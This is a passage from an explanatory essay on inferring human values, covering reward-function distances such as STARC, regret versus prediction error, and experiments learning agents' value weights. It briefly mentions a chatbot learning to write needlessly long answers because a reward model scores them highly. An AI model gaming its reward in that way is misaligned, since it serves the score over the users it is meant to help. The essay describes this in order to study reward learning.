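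The paper's first theorem shows that an observer who knows what the change is can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision would be better even when the unknown part of the model favours the first as much as possible. With the success rates above, the observer could rule out B if more than two thirds of the patients had good blood pressure from the start. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour.

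Some properties we would ordinarily call values are also hard to predict. Suppose an agent counts as intending to be fair if, by its own model, a person's sex or race makes no difference to the utility of its decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with a difference of zero. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the differences compatible with an agent's behaviour always span a range of 1. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

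Estimating human values is harder still, because the observer doesn't see the utility either. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The guaranteed minimum for A's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we assume nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the official measure, the minimum falls to −1, which is no guarantee.

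These are worst cases, and many of the models that fit the data are far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an observer who knows something about the causes of disease can rule some of them out. Prediction in new environments is still a better test than prediction in the old one, but we can apply it only where someone has watched the person. In all other environments, we depend on assumptions about what the person believes.

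### Distances between reward functions

Scaling, shaping and redistribution change a reward function without changing how it ranks policies, so a successful inference shouldn't have to recover the exact function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual models of human choice. Checking whether an estimate falls in the right equivalence class gives only a yes or no, while a distance can also measure how wrong the estimate is.

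The Euclidean distance between two reward functions, the square root of the sum of their squared differences, does not measure how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a million gives a function that is very far from the original but ranks policies in the same order. If all the rewards are tiny, a function is very close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

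Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid both problems by standardising the functions before comparing them. They first replace R with

c(R)(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy, such as choosing at random, would collect from s. Functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution become identical. Dividing by the size of the result removes differences of scale, and the last step is to measure the distance between the two standardised functions. It is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Halving it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

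The distance depends on the environment, as we can see by comparing "apple" with "left box".

| What the person can choose each round | Distance |
|---|---|
| Apple on the left or biscuit on the right | 0 |
| Either food from either box | 0.71 |
| Apple on the right or biscuit on the left | 1 |

In the middle row, the four options are apple left, apple right, biscuit left and biscuit right. "Apple" gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and "left box" gives them 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average of ½ from each reward leaves two vectors of length 1 that are √2 apart, and half of √2 is about 0.71. At this distance, a high reward under one function is no sign of a high reward under the other. Most pairs of reward functions are unrelated in this way. Skalse and Abate put such pairs at about 0.5 on the halved scale, but their formula gives 0.71. They proved that a slightly wrong discount factor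 can cause an error of 0.5, which is therefore large but not quite as bad as picking a reward function at random.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is closely tied to regret. Suppose that the true function is R, and that the estimate R̂ rates a policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses at most

U · d(R, R̂) · (J_max − J_min),

where d is the distance, J_max and J_min are the expected rewards of the best and worst policies under R, and U is a constant. They also prove that some switch of this kind loses at least a fixed fraction of the same amount. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret, and any other measure with these two properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. If U is large, though, even a small distance permits a considerable loss.

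To test this, they generated random decision problems with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for each of two older measures, EPIC and DARD. In a task with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances from samples. A function that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on the unhalved scale, which runs to 2. The estimate for the negative of the true function was 1.71. The estimates put the functions in the right order, but their absolute values meant little.

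The distance depends on the environment, but Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a real limitation, because one can calculate the distance for the environment in which the AI will act. That is reasonable for a robot with a fixed job. But a general AI may bring about situations that don't exist yet, and its designers may not know which environment to use.

### Low error and high regret

A real person's true utility function is unknown, so researchers usually test an estimate by its predictions. They hold back some of the person's judgements and count how many the estimate predicts correctly. This is the usual test for reward models, programs that score another AI's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

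An estimate can do extremely well on this kind of test and still be disastrous to act on. Suppose an AI chooses a woman's dinner from 10,000 dishes, which she values between 0 and 1. Its estimates are right except for one dish, which is worth 0 to her because it contains nuts and she is allergic to them. The AI's estimate for that dish is slightly above 1. If the test weights all the dishes equally, the average error is about 0.0001. Yet the AI will serve her that dish every evening because it has the highest estimate, and this is the worst choice it could make.

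A low average error limits regret if the test covers every option well enough. If each option makes up at least a share p of the test and the average error is ε, no single estimate can be wrong by more than ε/p. The option the AI rates highest is then at most 2ε/p worse than the best one. With the 10,000 dishes, this limit is about 2, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error would have to be a hundred times smaller to guarantee a regret of at most about 0.02. When the options are whole courses of events, p is usually tiny because there are so many of them.

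Acting on an estimate makes this worse, because the AI looks for whatever scores highest, including options that were rare in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it does on the outputs of an AI trained to score highly on it. For example, a chatbot may learn to write needlessly long answers because they score well, even though they are less useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that standard tests can be misleading because the chatbot's own answers may be very different from the ones in the test.

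A reward model with a worse prediction score doesn't necessarily lead to worse behaviour either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways of learning reward models. The models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well across 12 tasks.

According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), some researchers want to judge reward models by the policies they produce as well as by their accuracy. Judging the policies is closer to measuring regret, but Skalse and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation, and that a policy can do badly either because the reward model is wrong or because the policy was poorly trained. When the values being estimated belong to real people, someone must also judge the policy, and that judge can make the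 same mistakes as the people who supplied the data.

### Experiments with several tests

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tests to the same estimates. It starts with a list of named values, such as comfort and sustainability. The AI first learns a reward function for each value from pairs of trajectories, each labelled with a number for how much better one trajectory serves that value than the other. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives to each value. The agent's reward function is the weighted sum of the reward functions for the individual values.

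In one experiment, simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism against "proximity", which here means saving as many lives as possible. The environment has 1,200 states and 7 actions. For six firefighters with different priorities, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The learned functions also ranked more than 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly.

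The second experiment uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Ten simulated drivers choose routes by weighing sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The inferred weights led to exactly the same routes as the true weights, apart from ties, but some of the inferred weights were quite wrong. The table shows five of the drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

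| True weights | Inferred weights | Pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The first driver doesn't care about fuel, but the AI gives it a weight of 0.15. This error does no harm on the existing roads. Suppose the city opens an equally comfortable road that saves one unit of time but uses four more units of fuel. The driver would gain 0.67 by taking it, but the AI would avoid the new road because it estimates the gain as 0.45 − 4 · 0.15 = −0.15.

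The conditions were very favourable. All the agents maximised the kind of weighted sum the method assumes, and the AI inferred the weights from their complete policies instead of a sample of journeys. The comparisons in the first task were also numerically exact, which people's answers would not be. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results would apply to real data. The experiments are more useful for showing that an estimate can predict behaviour perfectly and rank most alternatives correctly but still be wrong about someone's priorities.

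Estimating the values of a whole society requires further measures. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into groups and estimate one set of weights for each group. They use three scores:

- Coherence is how often a shared definition of each value agrees with individual members' judgements about that value.
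- Representativeness is how often the weights for a person's group rank pairs of trajectories as that person does.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree.

More groups usually fit people better but differ less from one another, so the method favours a low value of (1 − representativeness) / conciseness. Two groups with representativeness 0.90 and conciseness 0.20 give 0.5, while five groups with 0.95 and 0.05 give 1, so the method would select the two groups. Calculating these scores requires only people's own comparisons, with no true function behind them. But representativeness is an average, so it can stay high even when the estimate is wrong about a minority. If the estimate reversed every preference of 2 people in 100 and was right about everyone else, representativeness would still be 0.98.

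### Is there a true utility function?

The simulated drivers have true weights because a programmer set them. Whether a real person has a true utility function is disputed, and if people don't have one, it is unclear what regret would measure.

Kosoy thinks people pursue real values imperfectly. When we notice a bias in our own behaviour, she argues, we usually think we did something stupid, not that we don't know what we want. This suggests we already have a standard for judging our actions. She doesn't expect a perfectly precise definition of that standard, but she thinks reasonable definitions would give similar utility functions, much as reasonable choices of computer give similar Solomonoff priors.

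Armstrong thinks human preferences are contradictory, incomplete and easy to manipulate, so the AI in his research agenda constructs a utility function instead of discovering one. One of his examples is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim, but has never thought about liposuction and so has no view of it yet for the AI to discover. They might reject liposuction if they first heard it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if they first heard it described as a clever shortcut. Armstrong would have the AI consider the opinions they could form without undue influence, but its designers would have to decide which influences are undue.

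On this view, we can't check the estimate against a hidden truth, so endorsement matters much more. But endorsement is an unreliable test because, like the men in Hibbard's photograph example, the person who hasn't thought about liposuction might sincerely endorse either answer, depending on who explained it.

*Why we need a theory of human values*, an essay by Armstrong, argues that the usual indicators of what people value could conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations. These indicators include what people choose, what they say they want, what they regret and what they would want after idealised reflection. Armstrong thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of them to follow, because they might all have stopped tracking human values. A commenter objects that idealised reflection isn't just another indicator, because it could consist of simulated people in ideal conditions trying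 to work out what human values are. We should therefore expect their answer to stay close to the truth. This is a good reply if such people would reach much the same conclusions wherever they started. But if their conclusions depended on which arguments they heard first, reflection would be one more procedure that partly creates its own result.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection, that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Someone might be unable to rank a career against a friendship, even after long thought, and not because the two are equally good. Any single utility function would then be wrong about this person, since it has to rank one above the other or score them equally. A set of functions that rank the two differently could be a better estimate. To test it, we would have to check that it leaves open the same comparisons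 the person does and gets the others right.

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how much the results of reasonable procedures differ, and researchers could investigate this without first settling whether a true function exists. They could apply several procedures to the same person, then calculate how much an AI acting on each estimate would lose, as measured by the other estimates. If the losses were small even in unfamiliar situations, Kosoy's expectation would look sound. Large losses would make the designers' choice of procedure a major decision about what the AI should value.
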